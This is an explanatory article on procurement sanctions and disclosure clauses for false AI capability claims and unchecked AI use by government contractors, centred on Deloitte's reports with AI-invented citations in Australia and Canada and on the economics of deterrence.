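# Procurement sanctions for false AI capability claims and unverified AI use by government contractors

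## False claims about AI and the penalties open to a public buyer

Procurement is the buying of goods and services by public bodies. When a supplier misleads a public body or sells it defective work, the buyer can ask for its money back, like any customer. A government also has remedies that most customers lack, such as suing for triple damages or barring the firm from public contracts for years. These responses are procurement sanctions. They apply to a supplier whose AI does not perform as advertised just as they apply to one that delivers defective concrete, and most of them are older than artificial intelligence.

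Fina and Suzor, in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (2025), put the potential value of US federal AI contracts, meaning the amount agencies could end up paying, at about $356 million in fiscal year 2022 and $4.6 billion a year later. Federal agencies also reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

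### Vendors that overclaim and contractors that do not check

An AI vendor is a company that sells an AI system or access to one. To win sales, it makes capability claims, which are statements about what the system can do, how well, or how safely. A capability claim that goes beyond the vendor's evidence is an overclaim, whether the vendor is lying or has never tested the claim.

An AI-using contractor sells the government something other than AI, such as a policy report or a set of accounts, and uses AI to produce it. It may never mention AI. The wrong it typically commits is unverified AI use, which means delivering AI output without checking that it is correct.

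An invented case shows why a vendor's exaggeration is hard to spot. A city buys a system that flags fraudulent benefit claims, and the vendor states that it catches 95% of them. The vendor got that figure by testing the system on 200 old cases it chose, some of which it had also used to build the system. On the city's files the true rate is 60%. The city cannot tell this when it buys the system, or for a long time afterwards, because a fraudulent claim that the system misses looks like an honest one. To measure the rate, the city would have to investigate several hundred claims by hand.

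Real agencies are often poorly equipped to do that work. Some officials told GAO that they struggled to get data scientists and other technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals, and that AI costs were hard to understand. In some cases, the vendor brought the AI to an agency that had no specific requirement for it, so the agency had no standard of its own to judge it against. GAO also found, as FedScoop reported, that agencies that do not collect lessons from earlier purchases miss the chance to reuse good contract terms, including testing requirements.

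Suppose a transport ministry hires a consultancy to write a review of bus safety with 120 references. An analyst at the firm drafts the literature survey with a language model, a program that generates text and can invent plausible references. Eleven of the cited articles do not exist. The ministry's staff read the summary, find it sensible and pay the invoice. They could have found the fake articles by looking up every reference, but that is much of the work they hired the consultancy to do.

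Once the ministry publishes the report, any reader with a library catalogue can expose the faults in it. The benefit system's failure rate stays hidden until somebody with access to the files tests it, and even then the vendor has defences. Fina and Suzor point out that officials use AI output to guide their decisions, so a vendor can blame the official's judgement for the harm. They add that models change after the sale, so the version the agency bought may no longer exist by the time of a lawsuit.

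Both problems have appeared in news reports, though the facts are not always settled. Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026) raised the question of whether a company had overstated its ability to predict global events. Robles (2026), in *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*, reported an appeals board's finding of possible forgery. If the board's suspicion is right, that contractor used AI to fabricate evidence, which is worse than failing to check AI output.

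### Five tools, from mildest to most severe

1. A disclosure duty obliges the supplier to tell the buyer whether, where and how it uses AI. The supplier loses some privacy about its methods. To penalise silence, the buyer must show that the contract required disclosure and that the supplier used AI without disclosing it.
2. Testing and audit rights let the buyer inspect records or try the system on its own data. The supplier loses control over the evidence about its product. The buyer needs a clause in the contract, but no proof of wrongdoing.
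3. A refund, or clawback, costs the supplier some or all of the price. The buyer must show that the work or the claim was false or defective, and usually need not show why. Deloitte's partial refund to the Australian government, over a report with invented sources, is the best-known example.
4. Fraud damages cost the supplier more than the buyer lost. Under the False Claims Act, set out in the U.S. Code's *§ 3729. False claims*, a company pays three times the government's loss plus a civil penalty. The government must prove that the claim for payment, or a statement behind it, was false, that the company acted "knowingly", and that a false statement was material, meaning that it could naturally influence payment.
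5. Exclusion bars the supplier from new public contracts for a time. In the United States an official must find one of the causes listed in *Subpart 9.4* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing. The causes include a fraud conviction and a history of unsatisfactory performance. Where there is no conviction or civil judgment, the evidence must make the cause more likely than not.

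The ranking is rough, since triple damages on a very large contract can cost a firm more than a short exclusion from a market where it sells little. Disclosure, testing and audit are hardly punishments on their own. They matter because they make the buyer more likely to discover a false claim.

### When a penalty deters

A supplier that weighs a lie as a business decision compares what it gains with what it stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a dictionary survey of the economics of enforcement, trace this reasoning to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and its modern revival to Gary Becker in 1968. Adapted to a public contract, the threat of sanctions deters a false claim when

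p(r + d + v) ≥ g

Here g is the supplier's gain from the false claim, and p is the chance that the government catches and sanctions it. The three losses are the refund r, the damages d on top of the refund, and the lost profit v on future contracts.

Suppose a vendor can win a $1 million contract only by overclaiming, and the work costs it $600,000, so its gain g is $400,000. Suppose p is 10% and the only sanction is a full refund. The expected cost of lying is then 10% of $1 million, or $100,000, which leaves the vendor with an expected profit of $300,000.

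To remove the incentive, the total loss must reach g/p, which is $400,000 divided by 0.1, or $4 million. The refund supplies $1 million of that. Three years without government contracts, for a firm that earns $1 million a year in profit from them, supplies the other $3 million. The required loss moves a good deal with p:

| Chance of sanction (p) | Total loss needed (g/p) | Needed on top of a $1 million refund | Years without contracts, at $1 million a year |
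|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1 million | nothing | 0 |
| 20% | $2 million | $1 million | 1 |
| 10% | $4 million | $3 million | 3 |
| 5% | $8 million | $7 million | 7 |

A refund alone is enough to deter false claims if the government catches four in ten of the vendors who make them. At low rates of detection it deters very little, and the government cannot increase it beyond what it paid. Fraud damages can be higher, but they also depend on the size of the contract. If the government loses the full $1 million, triple damages bring the vendor's bill to $3 million, including the refund. At a 10 percent chance of detection, the expected cost is $300,000, which is still less than the vendor's gain, leaving aside the per-claim penalty. Lost future business does not depend on the size of the contract. A firm that lied to win one small job can lose all its government business, which is why the value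 of that business, v, matters so much when the chance of detection, p, is low.

*Subpart 9.4* also limits v, because a debarment, the full form of exclusion, should generally last no more than three years. In this example, exclusion and a refund together therefore stop being enough once p drops below 10%. Also, v is large only for a firm that expects to keep winning profitable public work. *An Economic Analysis of Debarment* (Auriol and Søreide, 2017) models corruption rather than false claims about AI, but its result depends on the same term. In its model, debarment can deter firms that value future government contracts and face a real risk of detection, but it makes little difference in highly competitive markets.

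The other way to close the gap is to raise p. Much of the detection comes from insiders, who know how the product performed in tests. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf, and in fiscal year 2025 the Justice Department counted 1,297 such whistleblower suits and 401 investigations that the government opened itself. Those figures cover all kinds of fraud and don't show how many false claims went unnoticed. Nobody knows p for overclaims about AI, so the 10% above is an assumption.

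Polinsky and Shavell show that wrongful findings against the innocent reduce deterrence, as wrongful acquittals do, because a firm that may be punished anyway gains less by staying honest. If an honest vendor in the example faces a 3% risk of the same sanction, lying adds only seven percentage points to the risk. The expected loss from lying is then $280,000 (7% of $4 million), and the vendor is again better off lying. This is a serious concern with AI because even an honest vendor's system may perform worse in the field than it did in testing.

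### Careless error

All of this assumes that someone decides to lie. The consultancy with the eleven invented references did not decide to lie, but it did decide, perhaps without noticing, how much checking to do. The incentive has to influence that choice.

Suppose it takes a firm 20 hours and costs $3,000 to look up the 120 references in a report, and that this check cuts the chance of the report containing invented sources from 30% to almost zero. If readers expose such errors half the time and the firm then repays $100,000, skipping the check saves $3,000 but costs the firm $15,000 on average (0.3 × 0.5 × $100,000). A moderate refund is enough in this case because checking is cheap and careless contractors, unlike liars, do not hide the evidence.

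The calculation works only if the firm knows the risk. A partner who puts the chance of invented sources at 1% sees an expected cost of $500 and skips the check. Penalties alone would change that partner's mind only if the loss rose to $600,000. It would be far cheaper to tell the firm how often language models invent references, or to make a named person sign a statement that they have looked up each one. Such information is useless against deliberate liars, who already know that the claim is false.

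A buyer can also choose whether to penalise careless checking or the errors that result. Polinsky and Shavell compare a sanction for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with a sanction for the spill. The penalty for the careless act can be smaller, because it applies whether or not the tank ever leaks, and a smaller penalty is easier to collect from a firm with few assets. The equivalent for a consultancy would be a penalty for having no record of its checks, even if every reference turned out to be real. The buyer would then have to define adequate checking, whereas to claim a refund for a false reference it only has to find one.

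Under the US False Claims Act, the government does not have to prove that a contractor intended to defraud it. The Act defines "knowingly" to cover actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance of the truth and reckless disregard for it. An honest mistake that a reasonable check fails to catch is not covered, but a contractor that knows language models invent sources and submits their output unread is much more exposed. The standard is harder to apply to vendors, whom Fina and Suzor expect to argue that a model's faults emerged on their own and that nobody at the company knew. A company may face double rather than triple damages if it reports its violation within 30 days of learning of it and cooperates fully, before any case has begun or it knows of an investigation. This helps a firm that discovers its own mistake more than one that planned the deception.

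### Protection and punishment

In the United States, *Subpart 9.4* allows agencies to exclude a supplier only "for the Government's protection and not for purposes of punishment". The decision is discretionary and depends on whether the firm is fit to deal with now, so a supplier that has dismissed the people responsible and repaired its controls has a good argument for staying eligible. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors* (2015), courts can overturn an exclusion that officials imposed as punishment. The same overview lists statutes in which Congress made exclusion a punishment for particular offences, such as underpaying construction workers, but none of them deals with false claims about what a product can do.

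Deterrence is a more explicit aim in other systems. Town's *Ours Is to Reason Why* (2021) quotes the World Bank's principles, which include deterring corruption through the loss of future Bank-financed contracts. A US official, by contrast, could not lawfully use a g/p of $4 million as the reason for choosing three years.

Exclusion costs the firm $3 million in lost profit, whatever its purpose. But a vendor that expects to avoid exclusion by reforming once caught will discount that loss. If the vendor in the example thinks it has a one-half chance of exclusion if caught, v falls to $1.5 million and the total loss to $2.5 million. The expected cost of lying is then $250,000, compared with a gain of $400,000.

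## Refunds for reports with invented sources: Deloitte in Australia and Canada

The best-documented refund for unverified AI use comes from Australia, where much of the correspondence between buyer and supplier is now public.

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, for about A$440,000 (roughly US$290,000) to review whether the Targeted Compliance Framework was working as intended. The framework is the rules and software that penalise people on welfare who miss their obligations, for instance by pausing their payments. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, criticised the system for poor documentation and software defects that nobody had noticed (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*).

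### The invented sources

Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited an unfamiliar book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He knew at once that either an AI had invented the book or it was "the world's best kept secret", according to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025).

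On 22 August the Australian Financial Review asked Deloitte and the department about four doubtful sources. Two were books attributed to Crawford that do not exist, one was a law journal article that nobody could find, and one was a real article cited under the wrong title. Five days later the newspaper asked about a quotation from Amato v Commonwealth, a leading case on "robo-debt", the government's unlawful scheme for raising welfare debts automatically. Deloitte had quoted "Justice Davis" from paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's order. The judge's name is Davies, the order has no such paragraphs, and the case number Deloitte gave belongs to an unrelated migration case.

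Officials had looked at the footnotes before they accepted the report. Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released show that one official sent Deloitte a list of broken links and missing page numbers three days before delivery. The citations of the invented books had no links, so this check could not detect them. After the newspaper asked questions, staff looked up each reference and marked many for review, some because they could not find the source and others only because the date or author was wrong.

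In its first written response, on the evening of 22 August, Deloitte said the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". The invented quotation in the body of the report soon disproved this.

### Which use of AI caused the errors

Many readers concluded that an AI had done the analysis. The department published the corrected report on 3 October, and it stated that Deloitte had used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Rudge told Tadros and Karp that Deloitte had thereby confessed to using AI "for a core analytical task". Deloitte had already given the government a different explanation.

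It did so in a letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance, which oversees the consultant panel through which the employment department had hired the firm. The Department of Finance has since released the letter under freedom-of-information law. In it, Deloitte described one use of AI that the employment department had approved. Deloitte had proposed the tools and set out their risks, and the department, after its own assessment, agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool to help analyse the framework's computer code. The department held the licence and ran the tool on its own cloud systems.

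Deloitte then described two further uses, which it called "publishing related tasks". At the end of the review, its staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool, to shorten a summary of the Amato case. They also gave the AI a list of sources and a set of draft citations, and asked it to complete the citations in the required style. Deloitte confirmed that the tools had produced the faulty citations. It said its staff had reviewed the output but had missed some errors.

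Deloitte's letter specifically addresses the department's consent to the code analysis, but not to the other two uses. Deloitte did not claim that the department had approved them, admit that it had failed to ask, or argue that it had no need to. In the department's reply of 8 September, included in a file from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, deputy secretary Tania Rishniw contrasted these two publishing tasks with the code analysis, which the department had agreed to. She also noted Deloitte's acknowledgement that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. It is therefore very likely that nobody asked for consent to the publishing tasks, though Rishniw did not write that the contract prohibited these uses of AI.

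Rishniw also disputed Deloitte's assurance to Finance that the employment department knew the "nature and cause" of the errors. Rishniw wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologised for badly transcribed citations but had never attributed the errors to AI. HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports that Deloitte withdrew the statement on 12 September.

In the methods section of its corrected report, Deloitte disclosed the approved AI code analysis, which had not caused the errors. It left out the two tasks that caused them, so the confusion remained.

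This explanation of the cause comes from Deloitte, which had a reason to prefer it, since careless formatting damages a review less than careless analysis does. But it fits the known errors, which are mostly in the citations and the case summary.

### How the department recovered the money

The department paid Deloitte in instalments. In the letter of 8 September, Rishniw wrote that the last instalment depended on a final report "that met professional quality standards". The report had not met them, and Deloitte had broken its own disclosure policy, so Rishniw asked for the whole instalment back: A$97,587.11 including tax, or about 22% of the price. Deloitte agreed, and a department spokesperson confirmed the refund to CFO Dive in October.

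This route was fast and took little work, because the department only had to point to footnotes citing sources that did not exist. The errors came to light on 22 August, and the demand followed 17 days later.

This route also limited how much the department could recover. A buyer that ties a quality standard to the last instalment can reclaim that instalment fairly easily, but it needs other grounds to recover the earlier ones. The department had also already paid the last instalment. If it had withheld that payment for two months after delivery, it would still have had the money when the newspaper called, seven weeks after the date on the report, and Deloitte would have had to argue for payment. A larger final instalment would have put more of Deloitte's fee at risk.

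The panel agreement also provided for notice of a "Significant Event". The government added such clauses to its standard contracts in May 2023. According to *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a Department of Finance briefing for a parliamentary hearing, they require suppliers to report adverse findings by legal or professional bodies, and other matters that could harm the government's reputation or the supplier's compliance with the law. The government learns of a problem early through a notice, and contract managers gain a basis for acting on it, but the notice itself imposes no penalty on the supplier.

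Deloitte argued in its letter to Finance that no such event had occurred, because neither the report, the press article nor the findings of its own review could have a "material adverse impact" on any of the matters listed in the clause. If that list matches Finance's summary, the argument is weak, because six days later Rishniw wrote that the errors created a reputational risk for the department. Finance does not appear to have published a ruling. The clause did not give Finance early warning of the errors. Finance told senators that it had learned of them from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

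### An inquiry with no announced result

Finance had a stronger tool in the Supplier Code of Conduct, which has set minimum standards for government suppliers since July 2024. If a supplier breaches the code, the government can cancel its contract, exclude it from a tender or require it to fix the problem.

At the October hearing, Finance called Deloitte's behaviour "troubling". On 27 October it asked the firm how independent its internal investigators were from the project team, and whether other clients had raised similar concerns. It also wrote to every federal agency that had used Deloitte in the past year. The Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025) reported that the code inquiry was still open in early December, and that officials said they could seek more money if it found a breach. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte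 and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) adds that Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers.

No decision in the inquiry seems to have become public since then. Finance's briefing, prepared in January 2026, mentions that three successive reports on large consultancy contracts recorded no breaches of the code. Those reports cover only contracts of A$2 million or more, so the welfare review was too small to appear in them.

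There is also no sign that Deloitte lost federal work. The same briefing lists large consultancy contracts that were active in the second half of 2025. Deloitte held one worth A$7.5 million with the Department of Defence, another of about the same size with the Department of Education, and one worth A$9.1 million with Finance itself, for property advice. The list shows that these departments did not drop Deloitte immediately after the scandal, but not whether the firm lost any bids because of it.

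Finance has been tougher in other cases. In August 2024 it suspended McNair yellowSquares, a research firm, from the same consulting panel for misconduct that an outside investigation blamed on one employee. The suspension lasted just over a year, and McNair's managing director resigned. The Department of Finance's *Procurement of goods and services from KPMG* explains that KPMG, another of the big four, agreed not to bid for new federal work until 30 September 2026, after ethical concerns about its use of confidential client information. Neither case was about AI, but they suggest that Finance could have suspended Deloitte, or pressed it to stop bidding for new work, if it had judged the conduct serious enough.

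The Deloitte partner responsible for the report was leaving by December, and the employment department's secretary, Natalie James, believed that the firm had disciplined staff. In a letter of apology (Deloitte, 2025), the chief executive admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

### What a 22% refund deters

In the deterrence condition, p(r + d + v) ≥ g, the refund r was A$97,587 and the extra damages d were zero. The lost future profit v is unknown, but nothing public suggests that it was large. If v is also zero, the refund deters a shortcut only when the shortcut saves the firm less than p times A$97,587:

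| Chance that the shortcut leads to a refund (p) | Largest saving the actual refund offsets | Largest saving a full refund would offset |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | A$97,587 | A$440,000 |
| 50% | A$48,794 | A$220,000 |
| 10% | A$9,759 | A$44,000 |

The refund was large enough to discourage the shortcut that Deloitte described. The report had about 140 footnotes. Looking them all up would cost about A$3,500 at the rate in the earlier bus-safety review example, which was ten minutes and A$25 per footnote. The check is worth doing if skipping it carries more than a 3.6% chance of a refund of this size. Because the check is so cheap, Deloitte's problem was probably poor supervision rather than a calculated risk.

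The A$97,587 refund would do little to deter a bigger shortcut. If a firm let a model do A$100,000 worth of its analysts' work and never checked the results, it would save slightly more than it repaid, even if the government always caught it and made it pay that refund.

The refund was also small compared with the business at stake. Deloitte had won contracts worth almost A$25 million from the employment department alone since 2021, according to Tadros and Karp, and the refund was about 0.4% of that. At an assumed profit margin of 10%, losing a year of the department's work would have cost the firm about A$500,000, five times the refund.

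### Whether the findings stood

The department and Deloitte both maintained that the substance of the review still held and that none of the recommendations had changed. That position made it harder for the department to seek a refund of more than the last instalment, since a client that still relies on a report can hardly claim it was worthless.

Senator Barbara Pocock of the Greens called for a full refund, and Labor senator Deborah O'Neill said that a partial refund "looks like a partial apology". Rudge argued that nobody could trust the recommendations, because an AI had done the core analysis and Deloitte had not at first disclosed it. Deloitte's letter weakens this argument, since the department, unlike the public, knew about the code analysis and had agreed to it. Deloitte also says that human reviewers checked the tool's output, though an outsider cannot tell how well.

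Rudge's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Deloitte's corrected report replaced single invented references with five or more real ones. Rudge made this point to reporters, and it suggests that the original claims were not based on any particular source. Deloitte's own list of corrections also supports this. Six footnotes had cited one of the invented Crawford books, at several different page ranges, and Deloitte proposed replacing all six citations with the same real book chapter, without page numbers. An author who had taken these claims from specific pages of a real book would have known which book to cite.

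The invented sources weaken some findings more than others. Many of the report's footnotes refer to interviews, internal documents and the department's own data, and a finding about faulty software can rest on those without the law review articles. The legal passages are less secure. In the invented quotation, a judge states that officials must be satisfied on the evidence that a debt is owed, an important point in a review of whether an automated system follows the law.

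Deloitte had described its September revision of the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) as the product of a comprehensive review under its chief risk officer. On 3 February 2026, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced that revision with another version "to address identified corrections", according to a note on the report's page.

### Newfoundland and Labrador

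A second Deloitte report ran into the same trouble within weeks. The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid the firm's Canadian branch just under C$1.6 million, in eight instalments, for a plan to deal with its shortage of nurses and doctors. The province published the 526-page plan in May 2025. In November a local news outlet found citations of research papers that do not exist, in The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I.*

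Some of the invented papers supported conclusions about cost-effectiveness, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). Others listed real researchers as authors, including Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor who had worked with only three of the six people named as her co-authors. On this evidence, the Canadian errors were at least as serious as the Australian ones, because a cost-effectiveness estimate depends directly on the studies behind it.

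Deloitte Canada responded much as the Australian firm had. It stood by its recommendations, promised a small number of corrections and said it had used AI only to support some of the research citations, not to write the report. The province asked it to review the whole document, according to The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations*.

No refund has come to light. A refund in the same proportion as Australia's would have been about C$355,000. The province's contract may not have tied a final payment to quality, or the province may have chosen not to use such a term. Its government had little political reason to protect the report, because the previous government had commissioned and published it before a new premier took office in October. The province rewrote its contract templates to address AI risks, but the changes protect only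 later purchases.

A complaint to the province's regulator for chartered accountants also failed. Brake (2026) reported in August that the regulator said it could not investigate Deloitte Inc., the legal entity that had produced the plan. A firm can benefit from the reputation of a regulated profession while consulting through a company that the profession's regulator cannot investigate, so the client's main protection is the contract.

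Canada's federal government continued to buy from Deloitte despite the firm's failure with a provincial client. In September 2025 it had hired Deloitte to advise on how to use AI, under a contract worth up to C$1.1 million. Officials defended that contract in December but promised consequences if Deloitte broke the contract's conditions, according to paNOW's *Feds defend $1.1-million Deloitte contract for AI advice after firm admitted mistakes* (2025). In March 2026 the foreign ministry signed a new C$471,888 consulting contract with Deloitte LLP, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Contract Details* (2026). The federal government was not the injured client and had no obligation to punish the firm on a province's behalf.

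### Later cases

Further reports with apparent AI inventions appeared in 2026, but many had no public client. KPMG withdrew a report on the benefits of AI, according to *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (The Irish Times, 2026). *PwC published 'thought leadership' reports marred by AI hallucinations* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes flawed reports that PwC had published to attract consulting work in the Middle East. In November, critics accused Accenture of publishing research with as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies, according to *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026). The firms had issued these documents themselves, so there was no fee to refund. The cases still matter to public buyers because they suggest that weak checking is common among large consultancies and that Deloitte was not unusually careless.

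In September 2026, Andrew Little, the mayor of Wellington, New Zealand, said that AI had written "large chunks" of a publicly funded NZ$435,000 Deloitte report on the city council's staffing. The report counted some staff twice and overstated expenses by NZ$21.5 million, according to *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing* (Cross, 2026). Deloitte had not offered a refund.

The council would not need to prove the mayor's claim about AI to ask for its money back, because double-counted staff are a defect whether a person or AI made the error. A larger obstacle may be the report's fine print, in which Deloitte warned that its assumptions needed validation and that nobody should rely on them to make decisions. If the contract allowed Deloitte to deliver the work on those terms, the firm can argue that the council received what it paid for.

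## Clauses that make contractors disclose their use of AI

The Canadian Press obtained Newfoundland and Labrador's 2023 contract with Deloitte and found no terms on whether or how the firm could use AI. The province changed its contract templates ten days after journalists exposed the invented citations. It added new bid forms in January 2026, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. A disclosure clause now requires bidders to declare how they intend to use AI.

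### Silence and false answers

In common-law countries such as Canada, Australia and the UK, a firm negotiating a contract generally has no duty to volunteer facts that the other side has not asked about. A consultancy that drafts a report with a language model and doesn't tell the client may therefore have broken no rule, unless the contract forbids it or the firm has said something that makes its silence misleading, such as promising that named experts would write every chapter. If the report is bad, the client can complain about its quality, but often not about the firm's failure to disclose that it used AI.

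If a buyer asks directly whether a firm uses AI, and the firm answers "No" while its analysts are using ChatGPT, the firm has made a false statement of fact. If the statement helped persuade the buyer to sign, it is a misrepresentation, and the buyer may be able to cancel the contract or claim damages. Some buyers also write the consequences into their terms. The Government of Canada's *Legal text for SACC item*, a set of standard federal terms, allows the government to terminate the contract for default and declare the firm ineligible for others if the firm makes any false certification.

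Most bid forms cover only whether a bidder intends to use AI. A bidder that plans in March to use no AI and starts using it in June told the truth in its bid. To cover that firm, the buyer needs a clause that requires contractors to disclose AI use after the award as well.

The person who signs the disclosure may also not know whether staff used AI. An expert quoted in HR Reporter's *AI vendors and consultants* warned that clients can rarely see whether individual analysts are quietly using language models, and doubted that Deloitte as a company had known. A partner who ticks "No" in good faith has not committed fraud, but the firm may still be in breach, because contract liability does not usually depend on knowledge. California requires whoever signs the contract to sign the disclosure form too, which gives that person a reason to ask the staff first.

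### Any use, or only material use

Australia's model clauses require a seller to get the buyer's approval before it uses AI in providing a service. The federal government published them in March 2025, three months after it hired Deloitte for the welfare review. The Australian Government Solicitor, which helped to draft the clauses, describes them in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025). The approval requirement is very broad. *The DTA's Model AI Clauses*, by the law firm Mallesons, points out that it covers AI used for a consultant's background research or as a programmer's coding assistant.

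California requires less disclosure. Its standard IT terms, in the Department of General Services' *Generative AI ITGP*, apply only to generative AI, which produces content such as text, images and code. A contractor must report any generative AI that is part of what the state is buying. It must also report generative AI that it uses to do the work, but only if that use "materially impacts" the functionality of a system, the risk to the state or the performance of the contract. The State Administrative Manual's *Artificial Intelligence Introduction* gives examples of material use: writing source code, examining non-public data, and drafting reports "without human review".

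The report-drafting example leaves a gap because the contractor decides whether its own AI use is material. A firm that plans to have staff read the drafts may conclude that it has nothing to report. Deloitte says its staff reviewed the AI-completed citations, so a firm in the same position in California could argue that it had no duty to disclose. The state could answer that a report with invented sources is a serious breach of contract, so the AI use was material, but by then the damage would be done.

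California's disclosure form, the Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2024), is broader than the clause. The state asks whether the firm or its subcontractors will use or offer generative AI at all, and the signatory declares that they have reported "any GenAI use in the performance of this contract". A firm that fills in the form therefore cannot leave out uses it considers immaterial, but a firm that considers all its use immaterial may never fill it in.

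Newfoundland and Labrador wants bidders to declare "all intended or potential uses" of AI for the work. Under Massachusetts IT contracts, contractors must proactively disclose any use of AI in their products or services, according to the Massachusetts Comptroller's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In March 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies buy from, proposed that contractors list every AI system they use in performing a contract, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The GSA's clause now leaves out contractors' internal use.

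### Timing and content

A buyer that asks about AI use at the bidding stage can still choose another supplier. British guidance concentrates on this stage. The UK Government's *Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* (2025) offers central government buyers three optional example questions. Two are about using AI to write the bid, and include a request for the bidder to confirm that someone has checked the AI's text for accuracy. The third is about AI in the product or service.

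Australia's Department of Finance has added AI disclosure to the request forms for its consulting panels, including the one through which the government hired Deloitte. The department explained in an email to suppliers that an agency can now either refuse consent to AI altogether or consent and require the supplier to describe which systems it will use, how and to what extent it will use them, and how it will handle data. A supplier with consent may use only the approved systems, must run quality checks on their output, and must keep detailed records.

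The model clauses are optional, but panel suppliers must disclose planned AI use. The Australian Government's *Plan deliverables* scheduled this requirement for the end of 2025 and the addition of AI clauses to federal contracts more broadly for early 2026.

The best time to ask a contractor about AI use in a written report is probably on delivery, when the firm knows which chapters a model drafted and who looked up the references. California's rule comes close to this, because contractors must update their disclosure form as soon as they have new material use of AI to report. The form has a field for the model's number of parameters but none for human checks. Developers of closed models seldom publish that number, and it would not help an official find an invented reference.

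The Australian model clauses are weak on access to AI records after delivery, when the records matter most. Mallesons notes that the supplier has to hand over its AI records on request only while it is still using AI to deliver the service. Under the unamended clause, a department that asked for the logs only after a newspaper had questioned the finished report, as in the Deloitte case, might have had no right to them. Requiring suppliers to keep and produce the records for a year or two after the last payment would fix this.

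### Consent and penalties

Some disclosure clauses also give the buyer a veto over the contractor's use of AI. The Australian clauses do this, as do Newfoundland and Labrador's new rules. Barry Petten, the responsible minister, said the province may "investigate, approve, deny or modify" a vendor's use of AI. The supplier must also switch off AI functions when the province asks. California can reject a bid that carries too much risk and order a contractor to stop using unreported AI that has a material effect.

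Approving AI uses takes work, and Mallesons warns that a buyer who insists on approving each use separately could delay a large project. It suggests that buyers consider approving a system for several uses at once. Approval can also weaken a buyer's later complaint. The Australian employment department, for instance, did not base its refund claim on the AI code analysis it had approved.

| Buyer | What triggers disclosure | Can the buyer refuse? | Consequence of not disclosing |
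|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (model clauses) | Any AI used to provide the service | Yes, the seller needs approval first | Ordinary remedies for breach |
| California | Generative AI supplied to the state, or used with material effect | Yes, it can reject the bid or order the use to stop | Disqualification, breach, termination |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | All intended or potential uses for the work | Yes, before or after award | No specific penalty reported |
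| Massachusetts (IT contracts) | Any use in products or services | No specific right, but the state can end a contract without cause | No specific penalty reported |
| UK central government | Optional questions about the bid and the service | No specific right | None stated |

Only California spells out penalties in detail. Its *GenAI Procurement Policy & Procedures* (2025) require almost every written invitation to bid, whatever the contract's value, to warn that failure to report generative AI "may result in disqualification". On the form, the state says that missing information "may void any resulting contract". After the award, the state may treat non-disclosure as a breach if the failure has a material impact, and it reserves the right to terminate the contract.

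California also makes the contractor liable for any hallucination (false or baseless AI output) that harms the work, even if the contractor disclosed its use of AI. Without this term, a contractor could argue that a buyer who knew about the AI had accepted the risk of its mistakes.

Canadian rules on contractors' AI use vary by jurisdiction. The federal procurement department now requires suppliers to disclose AI use in advance, according to Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm's AI citation errors*. When The Canadian Press surveyed the provinces in March 2026, Alberta expected companies to document their AI use in case of an audit, and Saskatchewan and Nova Scotia had transparency rules for IT contracts. Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia had no provisions.

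### What honesty costs the contractor

A contractor that admits to using AI may lose the buyer's trust, and with it the contract or part of the price. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran thirteen experiments in which people judged professors, analysts, investment funds and others who did or did not disclose their use of AI. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed it, in several settings by roughly 16% to 20%. This held whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. But trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use.

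Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found something similar in *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI*, which reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. People rated colleagues who used AI as less competent and less motivated, and this affected how they assessed job candidates. Managers who often used AI themselves were more favourable to candidates who used it, so the penalty may shrink as officials get used to the tools. Neither set of experiments tested officials comparing bids, where written criteria and price leave less room for general impressions.

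Suppose disclosing AI use lowers a consultancy's chance of winning a contract from 30% to 25%, and the contract is worth $100,000 in profit. Disclosure then costs the firm $5,000 on average. If the firm conceals its AI use and the buyer finds out, it loses $200,000 in refunds and future work. With a 2% chance of exposure if it wins, concealment costs only $1,200 on average (0.3 × 0.02 × $200,000). The firm therefore earns more on average by lying, and the clause puts its honest competitor at a disadvantage.

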